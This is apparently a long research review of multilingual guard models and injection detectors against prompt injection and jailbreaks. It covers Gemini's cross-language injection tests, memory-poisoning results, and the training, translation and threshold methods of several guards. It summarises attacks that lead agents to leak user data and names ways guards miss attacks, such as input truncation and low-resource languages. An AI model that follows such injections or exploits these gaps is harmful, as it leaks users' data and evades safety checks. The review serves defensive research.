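In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested attacks in which Gemini reads an email containing an injection meant to make it send out the user's passport number. An automated search had found English injections that worked on Gemini 2.0 without its usual defences. When the researchers translated these into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, the success rate fell for 74% of them, especially the most effective ones. Some weaker injections succeeded more often after translation, most of all in Chinese.

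The search had selected wordings that worked in English, so almost any change, even an English paraphrase, might have weakened the best ones. The weakest ones had more room to improve. Without English paraphrases for comparison, the result doesn't show that Gemini is safer in other languages. All four languages also have plenty of data, and Shi and colleagues say they did not study the question systematically. They warn more generally against mistaking poor instruction-following for security.

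Their report also describes a defence that inserts special tokens into untrusted text every eight characters, which breaks up the words of an injection. The researchers expect this to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

The only test of injections in Tamil, *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026), is very small. Tanglish is a mixture of Tamil and English. Madhusudhanan wrote eight scenarios for the model Sarvam-105B, checked each version by hand, and ran each scenario once with the model's reasoning on and once with it off.

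| Language | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| English | 5 of 16 |
| Tamil | 1 of 16 |
| Tanglish | 5 of 15 |

The model completed all 23 harmless control tasks that it answered, so a general inability to read Tamil probably does not explain the single success. But if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference between English and Tamil at least this large about 17% of the time. They are not independent, because each scenario counts twice. Madhusudhanan says the counts do not support a comparison between languages.

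Other multilingual tests of agents leave the injection in English. *MAPS* (2025) translates only the user's instructions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory, using English injections inside documents in 20 other languages. The stronger of its two attacks succeeded in 66% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.5% against GPT-5.5. These results suggest that the non-English text around an English injection gives the model little protection. English injections on non-English pages are also common in Perplexity's data.

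Nobody seems to have published how often agents follow injections written in Swahili, Bengali or romanized Hindi and hidden in a web page or email. Researchers could measure this by running the same injections through a guard and an agent, and recording whether the guard missed each one and whether the agent followed it.

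## Experiments that train guards on more languages

If guards miss attacks in Swahili because they learned mainly from English examples, adding Swahili examples should fix this. The most direct check is to train the same model twice, once on English alone and once on English plus translations, and run both versions on the same multilingual test. *DeBERTaV3* (2021), the paper on the encoders behind Prompt Guard, does this for an ordinary language task in 15 languages. For a fair comparison of guards, both versions should get the same number of examples, since translating a dataset into ten languages can make it eleven times larger. The test also needs harmless prompts, to expose guards that flag nearly everything.

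No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Building MLJailDe

Jiang and colleagues started with 300 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts in English and used 270 of each for training. A language model translated every training prompt into the ten low-resource languages of their test, three times per language, and translated each version back into English. The translations then had to pass two filters:

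1. **Meaning.** A model scores how accurately the back-translation matches the original, from 1 to 5. The researchers drop versions that score below 4.
2. **Function.** For a harmless prompt, a model answers the original and the back-translation, and the two answers have to agree. For a jailbreak, a model answers the translated prompt, and the researchers keep the translation only if it still draws a harmful answer.

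The researchers kept the best of three versions of each prompt in each language, or none if all three failed. This left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including the English ones. About 73% of the harmless translations were kept, but only 36% of the jailbreak translations, or roughly 84 to 112 per language.

The encoder turns each prompt *i* into a vector *hᵢ* of 768 numbers. During training, two further layers shrink it to 128 numbers and scale the result to length 1:

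*uᵢ* = *W₂* · ReLU(*W₁hᵢ* + *b₁*) + *b₂*, and *zᵢ* = *uᵢ* / ‖*uᵢ*‖

*W₁*, *W₂*, *b₁* and *b₂* are learned numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and ‖*uᵢ*‖ is the length of *uᵢ*. The similarity of two prompts is *sᵢⱼ* = *zᵢ* · *zⱼ*, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. MLJailDe combines two losses, and the contrastive one draws prompts with the same label together:

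*L*(contrast) = Σᵢ (−1 / |*P(i)*|) Σₚ log [ exp(*sᵢₚ* / τ) / Σₐ exp(*sᵢₐ* / τ) ]

Here *i* runs over the 64 prompts that the model processes at once, *P(i)* is the set of other prompts among them with the same label as *i*, and |*P(i)*| is its size. The index *p* runs over *P(i)*, and *a* runs over all the prompts except *i*. The constant τ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity. In an invented example, a jailbreak has a similarity of 0.6 to another jailbreak and 0.5 to a harmless prompt. The fraction in brackets is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.8 and 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

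This formula does not include language. A Tamil jailbreak and an unrelated English one count as a matching pair, so the loss trains the encoder to ignore language. Jiang and colleagues also tried counting only translations of the same prompt as matches, which gave 100% recall but noticeably lower precision.

The second loss trains the classifier:

*L*(class) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *w₁yᵢ* log *ŷᵢ* + *w₀*(1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *ŷᵢ*) ]

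*N* is the number of prompts, *yᵢ* is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a harmless prompt, and *ŷᵢ* is the guard's score between 0 and 1. The weights *w₁* and *w₀* are inversely proportional to the size of each class and add up to 1. With the counts above, *w₁* is 0.643 and *w₀* is 0.357, so an error on a jailbreak counts 1.8 times as much as an error on a harmless prompt. A Burmese jailbreak gets the same weight as an English one, although the researchers say the weighting helps with low-resource languages.

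The total loss is λ*L*(contrast) + (1 − λ)*L*(class), with λ = 0.55. At λ = 1 the classifier gets no training, and the detector flagged everything.

### What the translations add

The table shows the results of changing one part at a time, and of using neither the contrastive loss nor the weights. The counts follow from the recall and precision on the test set of 330 attacks and 330 harmless prompts.

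| Training | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts only | 10.6% | 97.2% | 35 | 1 |
| Plain translations, no filters | 98.5% | 95.0% | 325 | 17 |
| Filtered translations (full method) | 97.3% | 99.7% | 321 | 1 |
| Filtered, no class weights | 96.1% | 98.4% | 317 | 5 |
| Filtered, no contrastive loss | 94.8% | 93.7% | 313 | 21 |
| Filtered, neither | 97.0% | 96.7% | 320 | 11 |

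Training on translations helps a lot here, but the 10.6% figure overstates how much, because the contrastive loss seems to have harmed the English-only version. With ordinary training, adding translations raised the same encoder's recall from 47.3% to 97.0%.

The researchers also fine-tuned four large language models as detectors on the same data, and three improved. Recall rose from 40.0% to 90.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 36.1% to 93.6% for Qwen3 14B and from 13.9% to 68.2% for Llama 2 7B. Recall for Qwen2.5 14B stayed at 35%, and its precision fell from 74% to 64%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 had been trained on too little text in these languages. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of their own encoder, which had been trained on English text.

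The translated training set has 3,471 prompts and the English one has 540, so some of the gain could come from more training. The source collection contains thousands of other English prompts, enough for an English-only set of the same size.

The evidence for the filters and the extra losses is much weaker. Filtering removed 16 false alarms but added four missed attacks, which would be a worthwhile improvement if it were reliable. However, results varied across five runs of the full method, with F1 scores of 0.985, 0.969, 0.966, 0.971 and 0.974 and between 1 and 10 false alarms. The headline F1 of 0.985 is the highest of the five and lies above the 95% confidence interval for their mean of 0.973 (0.964 to 0.982). Plain translation scored 0.967 and ordinary training on filtered data scored 0.968, both within the range of the five runs.

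The researchers also plotted scores on the test set after each round of training. F1 peaked at 0.985 in the eleventh round, and two rounds later precision had fallen to 84.3%, which means about 61 false alarms. They don't describe a separate validation set for choosing when to stop training. If they used the test results to choose, the headline score is too high for that reason as well.

### Languages missing from the training data

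Jiang and colleagues then left one language at a time out of training and tested the detector on it. The detector caught 285 of the 300 attacks and raised two false alarms, both in Burmese. Burmese also had the lowest recall, 83.3%, while Urdu and Javanese had perfect scores. The average F1 was 0.971. With six languages left out at once, recall was above 94%.

Despite these results, it is doubtful that the detector learned to recognize jailbreaks regardless of language, because its encoder is DeBERTaV3, which *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) describes as a monolingual model pretrained on English Wikipedia and books. Eight of the ten languages each use a script that none of the others uses. When Urdu was left out, the training prompts contained no Arabic script, yet the detector classified all 60 Urdu prompts correctly, probably without understanding them. By contrast, the classifier that Kabir and colleagues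 trained on Bangla script did badly on Bangla written in Latin letters.

The source of the prompts suggests another explanation. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) took their jailbreaks from two collections of shared templates and their harmless prompts from ordinary chats with a language model. A template is a ready-made text, often a long role-play, into which a user inserts a harmful request. For one collection, the researchers sampled templates in proportion to their popularity, so the same template can occur many times with different requests. A random split can put copies of a template in both the training and test sets. Jiang and colleagues do not report keeping these copies together.

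Length, line breaks, punctuation, digits and names such as "ChatGPT" mostly stay the same in translation, so an encoder that can't interpret Urdu can still detect them. Like Prompt Guard, MLJailDe accepts at most 512 tokens, about a third of the average test prompt. If the harmful request comes at the end of a long template, it may fall outside the detector's input.

One could test this by training a classifier only on length, punctuation and words in Latin letters. If it did nearly as well, the test would be a poor measure of understanding. Jiang and colleagues report no such control, but they replaced the English encoder with the multilingual mDeBERTa, and F1 was 0.995, only one or two points higher. If the test required reading ten languages, mDeBERTa's advantage should have been much larger.

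Even without such cues, 60 source prompts are too few to show that the detector raises few enough false alarms for production, though they are enough to show that translations greatly improved detection of these attacks. Having no false alarms on 30 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. To get that limit down to 1%, the researchers would need about 300 different harmless prompts with no false alarms. Detectors can also miss more attacks as new ones appear. When Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of English data, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

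Their paper also helps estimate Prompt Guard 2's recall in English, which is missing from the 11-language test. On their English collection, a version of Prompt Guard, probably the first, missed 13.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. If Prompt Guard 2 did equally well in English in the 11-language test, it caught about 26 of the 30 English attacks and 148 of the 300 others, so its recall was about 37 percentage points higher in English. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have used different versions and thresholds.

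### Choosing the training languages

Experiments on guards for harmful content provide better evidence about which languages to add. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, on machine translations of about 30,000 labelled English examples. They grouped the 100 languages by the similarity of their average vectors and chose 13 well-resourced languages for training, one or two from each of eight groups.

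They then tested 11 other languages, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala. The larger version's F1, averaged over six benchmarks, was 86.3% in English and 82.6% to 86.3% in these languages. Unlike the encoder in MLJailDe, XLM-R was pretrained on unlabelled text in all of them, so real transfer between languages is more plausible.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed only the training languages. The table gives average F1 on six languages from each group.

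| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| Hindi | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6% | 87.4% |

Training on a related language helps more than training on an unrelated one, though never by more than 4 points, and using both looks best. But the averages don't show that the guards also shift towards flagging more requests. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, adding Chinese to Hindi raised F1 in the Indic languages from 89.0% to 92.5%. On a JailbreakBench set that pairs harmful and harmless requests, F1 fell from 72.4% to 69.9%. A guard that flagged every request in that set would score about 67%, and by this measure the smaller CREST model did no better in Icelandic, Sinhala, Pashto and Hausa, where it scored between 66% and 68%. Bansal and Mishra don't report false-positive rates.

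Training on the target language gave little advantage over training on Hindi. In Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7% and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9%. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored 86.1% and the Sindhi-trained one 85.6%. The gap between these two models was larger across 15 Indic languages, where the Hindi-trained model averaged 85.6% and the Sindhi-trained one 78.0%. Machine translation into Hindi is probably better than into Sindhi, so for a language with poor translation tools, good data in a related language may be the better starting point.

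In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained the same Llama 3.1 8B model on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each version on 17. On their own test prompts, average F1 rose from 79.1% with English and Hindi to 84.3% when they added Arabic and Japanese. Adding eight more languages raised it by only one point. The pattern was the same on PolyGuard's test prompts, where F1 was 70.7% with two languages, 78.6% with four and 79.0% with twelve.

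The guard trained on four languages had not seen 13 of the 17 test languages, so a good deal of what it learned carried over to new languages. But all 17 have a fair amount of digital text, so the plateau doesn't mean that four languages would be enough for Yoruba or Burmese. The finished guard lost about 20 points when Abdullahi and colleagues tested it on African languages.

### Better translations and natural conversations

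The finished guard is NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. Joshi and colleagues built its training data from an English safety dataset in four stages:

1. A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones.
2. Another model rewrites the cultural examples for the target culture, still in English, by changing names, places, food and customs. Four models then vote on the new label, and the researchers keep the example only if the majority agrees with the original label.
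3. Google Translate puts everything into eight languages.
4. The researchers translate each text back into English and drop it if an English guard now gives it a different label. A language model also removes translations with low quality scores.

Together with synthetic jailbreaks, this produced 386,661 examples in nine languages without human labelling. The table shows F1 scores as the researchers added each part. The average covers eight tests, and the last three columns show results for individual tests.

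| Guard | Average | NVIDIA's test prompts | PolyGuard's test prompts | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only predecessor | 64.2% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 35.3% |
| Translation without cultural rewriting | 81.7% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 59.9% |
| + cultural rewriting | 82.8% | 85.6% | 78.9% | 62.9% |
| + jailbreak examples | 83.1% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| + quality filter | 84.2% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 67.0% |
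| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 83.1% | 84.9% | 84.7% | 64.5% |

Ordinary translation accounted for 17.5 points of the average 20-point gain. The later steps barely changed the score on NVIDIA's own prompts, but cultural rewriting added 4 points on PolyGuard's prompts and the quality filter added 4 on XSafety. A team that tested only on its own prompts would have missed these gains and might have dropped both steps.

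Each guard does best on data made the same way as its training data. PolyGuard leads by 5 points on its own prompts, and NVIDIA's guard leads by 5 points on NVIDIA's test responses. NVIDIA's paper gives only F1 for harmful content, and several of its outside benchmarks consist entirely or mostly of harmful prompts, so it is unclear how often NVIDIA's guard blocks harmless ones.

Guards can also be trained on real conversations instead of translations. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and 0.43 million were natural conversations between people and language models. They also trained versions on each part separately. The table gives F1 on PolyGuard's own test and on a group of outside benchmarks, and recall on a second group of outside benchmarks that contains only harmful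 texts.

| Base model | Training data | Own test, F1 | Outside benchmarks, F1 | Outside harmful texts, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Translated | 85.0% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural | 64.7% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both | 83.8% | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Translated | 84.3% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Natural | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Ministral 8B | Both | 83.4% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
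| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Translated | 82.2% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Natural | 59.4% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Both | 80.1% | 70.4% | 78.8% |

Training on natural conversations gives poor results on PolyGuard's own test, which consists of translations. On the outside benchmarks, however, the two larger models did at least as well when trained on natural conversations as when trained on more than three times as many translations. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training on both is the most robust. That holds if a guard also has to do well on translated text, but adding natural conversations to the translations raised F1 on the outside benchmarks by less than half a point. Recall rose more, by up to 4 points, but without harmless texts in the test, part of that gain could come from guards flagging more texts overall.

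The most common harms are sexual content and sex crimes in the natural conversations, but non-violent crime and hate in the translated set, so the comparison reflects differences in subject as well as in how natural the language is. Removing the worst translations improved results on some benchmarks and worsened them on others. The study doesn't include an English-only version of PolyGuard, so it doesn't measure how much the 16 added languages contributed.

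### An adapted model and an unadapted one

SEALGuard has the most dramatic improvement in this literature. Shan and colleagues started from SeaLLM, a chat model for Southeast Asian languages, and raised its F1 on their ten-language test from 25.8% to 98.1%. They used low-rank adaptation, the light form of training that NVIDIA chose for its guard. It adds a small correction to the original weights:

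*W*(new) = *W*(original) + *AB*

If *W* is an *h* × *h* matrix, then *A* is *h* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *h*. With *h* = 3,584 and *r* = 8, *A* and *B* together contain 57,344 numbers, less than half a percent of the 12.8 million in *W*, and training changes only the numbers in *A* and *B*.

Training the chat model as a guard improved its result by 72 points over instructing it to act as one. Both versions had the same multilingual pretraining, and the researchers did not train a third on the English examples alone. The improvement therefore shows that training on the task matters, but not how much the examples in the nine other languages contributed.

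SEALGuard's recall of 97.2% and precision of 98.9% imply that it flagged only about 0.6% of the safe prompts, but the test may have been easy. Every safe prompt comes from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots, and every unsafe one comes from other datasets, so a classifier could score very well by learning what an Alpaca instruction looks like in ten languages. The researchers kept all translations of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test, but the jailbreaks on both sides use the same nine techniques. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 97.3%, which may be another sign that the test is easy.

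Fomin measured how much such clues can raise accuracy in tests that are mostly in English. On six datasets with official test sets, the classifier's accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher when it had trained on other examples from the same dataset than when it had not. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap. Neither Shan and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report results on outside benchmarks. The same doubt applies to the small African-language guard that Azime and colleagues trained.

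### Indirect injections in English and Bangla

Most of these guards look for harmful content, and MLJailDe looks for jailbreaks. For injections hidden in emails, tables and other material, the main training experiment is the one by Muhtadi and Tazwar. Their detector combines two scores:

*p* = α*p*(model) + (1 − α)*p*(characters)

*p*(model) comes from Qwen2.5 1.5B fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation. *p*(characters) comes from a simple classifier that counts sequences of one to three characters and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts. The researchers tried 21 values of α between 0 and 1 and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

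The table includes the versions and baselines from the earlier comparison of parity scores and adds others. The false-positive rates are again calculated from precision and recall, given that five sevenths of the test texts are attacks.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Character sequences (support vector machine) | 76.9% | 64.9% | 10% | 0.84 |
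| XLM-RoBERTa | 85.6% | 91.2% | 55% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B without low-rank adaptation | 85.2% | 95.0% | 70% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with low-rank adaptation | 89.4% | 97.9% | 53% | 0.91 |
| Combined score | 92.1% | 89.2% | 11% | 0.93 |
| Boosted decision trees on the same signals | 91.3% | 86.5% | 7% | 0.94 |

The character classifier has a lower F1 than flagging everything because the test contains so many attacks, but it is far better at telling attacks from harmless texts. Adding it to the language model cut false alarms from 53% to 11% of harmless texts but lowered recall by 9 points. It also narrowed the F1 gap between English and Bangla from 6.8 to 5.2 points.

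All versions of the detector were trained on both English and Bangla. Without an English-only version for comparison, the results don't show whether the Bangla examples narrowed the gap.

Muhtadi and Tazwar also put the combined detector in front of seven language models that answered questions about an email, a table or a piece of code but could not take actions. When the detector flagged a text, the researchers added a warning to the model's instructions instead of blocking the text. On average, the share of successful attacks fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla.

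Much of the difference between the two languages comes from one model, Qwen3.5 9B, whose rate fell by 30 points in English and 12 in Bangla. Without it, the average reductions are 6.4 and 4.8 points. But the warning also reduced the share of attacked tasks in which that model both resisted the attack and completed the user's request, from 19% to 2%. Blocking flagged texts outright would have stopped more attacks, but it would also have withheld the 11% of harmless texts that were wrongly flagged.

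## Experiments that translate the input or compare it with known English attacks

A team that can't retrain its guard can translate each text into English before the guard reads it. It can also replace the classifier with a list of known English attacks and block any text that resembles one of them. Or it can use separate thresholds or guards for different languages, or refuse messages in some languages.

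### Translating before classifying

With a perfect translator, a guard would score as well in every language as it does in English. In the benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B lost 19 points of F1 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. Translation could recover at most those 19 points, and real translators will recover less.

The largest comparison, *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), covers toxicity (insults, abuse and hate speech), not injection. It uses ten datasets of human-written, human-labelled text in 17 languages. It runs toxicity classifiers on the original texts and on English translations by several systems, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's NLLB-200. The table gives the best AUC for each approach in 11 of the languages.

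| Language | Original text, classifier trained on the same dataset | Original text, other classifier | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
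| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat a classifier trained on the same dataset in only three of seven. A team with good labelled data in the right language therefore has little to gain from translating, though most teams don't have such data.

The count of 13 includes Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both approaches did worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.38 and 0.49. Both also did worse than chance in Hindi and Hebrew. Swapped labels could produce this pattern, but whatever the cause, a win in these languages doesn't help an operator. In the other ten languages that allow the comparison, translation won in nine and lost in Arabic.

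The comparison also favours translation because Bell and colleagues report the best result on the test data. For Thai, they could choose from 20 combinations of five translation systems and four classifiers that accept English, but only one of those classifiers could read Thai directly. With the same classifier for both approaches, translation still performed better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems, so it helped least where English-trained guards are likely to be weakest. Alanova and colleagues cite the study as showing that translation is especially useful for low-resource languages. The study does show this for one kind of classifier. Llama 3.1 8B, acting as the judge, was more accurate on translations than on originals in six of the seven lower-resource languages.

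Some translation models also refuse to translate. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some toxic texts, so the classifier evaluated the refusal instead of the text. Fine-tuning the model on translation reduced refusals in every language, but it improved detection mainly in well-resourced languages and could worsen it in others.

### A translating guard for 132 languages

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a content-safety guard in which one module identifies the language, another translates any non-English text into English, and a three-billion-parameter model judges the result. The guard's accuracy was 97.2% on 500 English test texts and 70.4% on translations of those texts into 132 languages.

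Upadhayay and Behzadan trace the low scores in several languages to translation failures. They built their translator from mBART-50, which already covered about 50 languages, and trained it on the rest. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 40 in the languages mBART-50 already covered and 19 in the new ones.

The guard can be compared with Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text, in the seven languages other than English that Meta supports. X-Guard's accuracy averaged 77.8% in these languages, about 19 points below its English score. Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.3%, only 13 points below its own English score of 92.4%. X-Guard was ahead in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, but behind in French, Spanish and Italian, by 17, 10 and 7 points. Good translators exist for all three, so a better one might close much of this gap. (Llama Guard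 3 1B scored between 48% and 54% in all eight languages, which makes this the third research group to find it close to guessing.)

### What translation costs an injection detector

Translating the input before checking it adds delay, because a translator generates its output token by token, while a small classifier processes a text in one pass. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a 1,000-token web page would take ten seconds to translate before the guard could start. An agent that opens many pages would face a delay on each one.

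Translation can also remove the evidence that a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues gave people rating translations an example in which a request about hot-wiring a car becomes one about starting it. A guard that checks the translation is right to allow it, but the protected model still receives the original request.

Such losses may affect injection detectors more than toxicity classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override instructions. A translator may turn an abrupt command into a polite request or drop the odd formatting that made a passage look like a system message. If the translator is a language model, it may also follow the injected instructions instead of translating them. Bell and colleagues' results don't measure these problems, because an insult usually remains recognizable after translation.

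Translation looks more promising for guards that compare a user's request with an agent's next action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggested it as a possible remedy for needless blocking but did not test it. In their experiments, rewording a request in English changed verdicts much less than putting it into another language, so even a rough English translation might be good enough. Translating the request would also remove the mismatch between a Turkish request and an agent's English restatement of the task.

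### Sentra-Guard's near-perfect scores

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025) report in *Sentra-Guard* that their detector, which translates each prompt into English, reached 99.98% accuracy on jailbreaks and injections, with an average delay of 47 milliseconds. After translation, the system computes three scores: one from a fine-tuned classifier, one from similarity to stored harmful and safe prompts, and one from a general-purpose model that judges whether the text fits the label "harmful". It blocks a prompt if the weighted sum of the scores reaches a threshold and sends uncertain cases to a person.

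The paper contradicts itself too often for these results to count as evidence. Hasan and colleagues set aside 15% of the HarmBench-28K dataset for testing. If the dataset has 28,000 prompts, as its name suggests, that is about 4,200, but they report results on 24,145. They kept only 30% of the dataset, about 8,400 prompts, out of training, so most of the test prompts would also have been used for training. They also say they reserved a second dataset for evaluation, but they list it among the classifier's training data.

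Some of the scores are impossible. The paper reports 99.96% accuracy on 100 harmless prompts, where accuracy can only be a whole percentage. Sentra-Guard also can't finish in the reported 47 milliseconds, because the general-purpose model it runs alongside its other two parts takes 385 milliseconds on its own. With GPT-4o as the protected model, French and Arabic prompts took only 3 to 5 milliseconds longer than English ones, which would be very fast for translating a whole prompt. Hasan and colleagues don't name the translator or time it separately.

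The paper claims protection in more than 100 languages, but its multilingual test covers only English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. The paper reports detection above 96% in every case, but its table shows 94.3% for Arabic prompts sent to Mistral 7B. Detection in English ranges from 96.5% to 99.5% depending on the protected model, which is odd because the filter checks prompts before they reach the model.

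Even if the numbers were reliable, the experiment couldn't show how much translation helps, because it didn't test the system without translation. The system also cuts every prompt to 64 tokens, so it could miss a harmful request at the end of a long prompt. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that translation may lose the attacker's intent in low-resource languages and heavily mixed text, where guard models most need improvement.

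### Comparing a text with 13,811 English attacks

Alanova and colleagues tested a method that needs neither a translator nor a trained classifier. A multilingual embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, processes a fixed list of English attacks in advance. The researchers call this list a codebook. When a message arrives in any language, the same model turns it into a vector *f(x)*, and the filter computes

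*s(x)* = maxᵢ *f(x)* · *cᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the vector of the *i*th attack. All vectors have length 1, so each product is the cosine similarity between the message and one known attack, and *s(x)* is the similarity to the closest one. The filter blocks the message if *s(x)* reaches a threshold. Comparing a message with 13,811 attacks, using vectors of 1,024 numbers, takes about 14 million multiplications, which is very little work for a modern computer.

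The researchers started with 15,237 unsafe examples from a public collection of injections. After removing duplicates and faulty entries, they kept an example only if Prompt Guard or Qwen3Guard flagged it. The codebook therefore contains no attacks that both guards miss, and the filter may have trouble detecting those attacks too.

For the tests, Alanova and colleagues translated English prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with M2M100, a small open model, and with Google Translate. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1%, with results for M2M100 before the slash and for Google Translate after it.

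| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections built from common templates | 91.9% | 82.9% / 85.3% | 80.1% / 87.7% | 78.5% / 82.3% |
| Same collection as the codebook | 25.6% | 22.2% / 22.2% | 21.6% / 22.8% | 20.1% / 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0% / 18.0% | 17.0% / 21.0% | 17.0% / 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.2% / 5.8% | 4.5% / 5.3% | 6.1% / 6.4% |

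On the templated injections, the filter loses only 4 to 13 points when they are translated, a good result for a method with no training in any of these languages. On Aegis 2.0, it shows almost no gap between languages because it misses almost all the harmful content in every language. Its results depend far more on the type of attack than on the language. Aegis 2.0 covers many kinds of harmful content, and the filter's list of injections can't be expected to resemble all of them.

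Alanova and colleagues conclude that the method works on familiar templates and fails on varied content. The second row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. The prompts in that row come from the same collection as the codebook, and the researchers describe them as fairly uniform, but recall is only 26% in English. Harmless prompts in that collection may resemble the attacks too closely.

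The paper also gives two sets of AUC values for the templated injections. For Russian translations by M2M100, one table gives 0.854 and another gives 0.985. A detailed table shows that the filter caught 93.1% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.6%. Its AUC must be at least 0.931 × 0.954, or about 0.89, so 0.985 is probably correct.

When placed in front of three language models, the filter reduced successful attacks by an average of 96% on the codebook's own collection and 19% on Aegis 2.0. It can't have stayed within the 1% limit while achieving the 96% reduction. With Russian translations by M2M100, five attacks on Qwen3 4B succeeded after filtering, which the paper gives as 62.5% of the prompts that got through. Only eight of 500 unsafe prompts therefore passed, so the filter blocked 98%. On the same kind of prompts, the researchers report that catching even 75.5% meant flagging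 34.5% of harmless ones. An operator who wanted the 96% reduction would have to accept false alarms on at least 34.5% of harmless prompts.

An operator can add new attacks to a codebook without retraining. But because *s(x)* is a maximum, adding entries can raise the score of a harmless text or an attack but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues used the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it, recall on Arabic translations by M2M100 rose from 52% to 70%, and the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 29%.

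### Separate thresholds

The same experiment shows that a badly placed threshold can cause much of a language gap. With the full codebook, the filter caught 98% of English attacks from the codebook's collection and 70% of their Arabic translations, but it also flagged 80% of harmless prompts in English and 29% in Arabic. Both attacks and harmless prompts scored lower in Arabic, so a single threshold was much stricter on English.

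The figures match the study's single threshold of 0.66. Results for other thresholds make it possible to compare the languages at similar false-positive rates:

| Comparison | English recall | Arabic recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold, 0.66 | 98% | 70% | 28 points |
| About 29% false positives in both | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| At most 1% false positives in both | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

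About 20 of the 28 points come from the shared threshold, and the remaining 8 from the filter's weaker ability to separate attacks from harmless prompts in Arabic. Separate thresholds would narrow the gap between the two languages, mostly because the filter would catch fewer attacks in English, and it would still not work well in either language.

A threshold that suits a language on one kind of text may also fail on another. For a 1% false-positive rate in English, the filter needs a threshold of about 0.68 on the templated injections and 0.79 on the codebook's collection. An operator who chose 0.68 based on the templated set would flag between 28% and 80% of the harmless English prompts in the codebook's collection. The thresholds for English and Arabic on the codebook's collection differ by only about 0.06, compared with about 0.11 between the two English thresholds.

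Operators therefore need harmless examples from their own traffic in each language, and a strict false-positive limit requires many of them. With 200 examples, a 1% limit allows only two false positives, so one unusual message can noticeably move the threshold.

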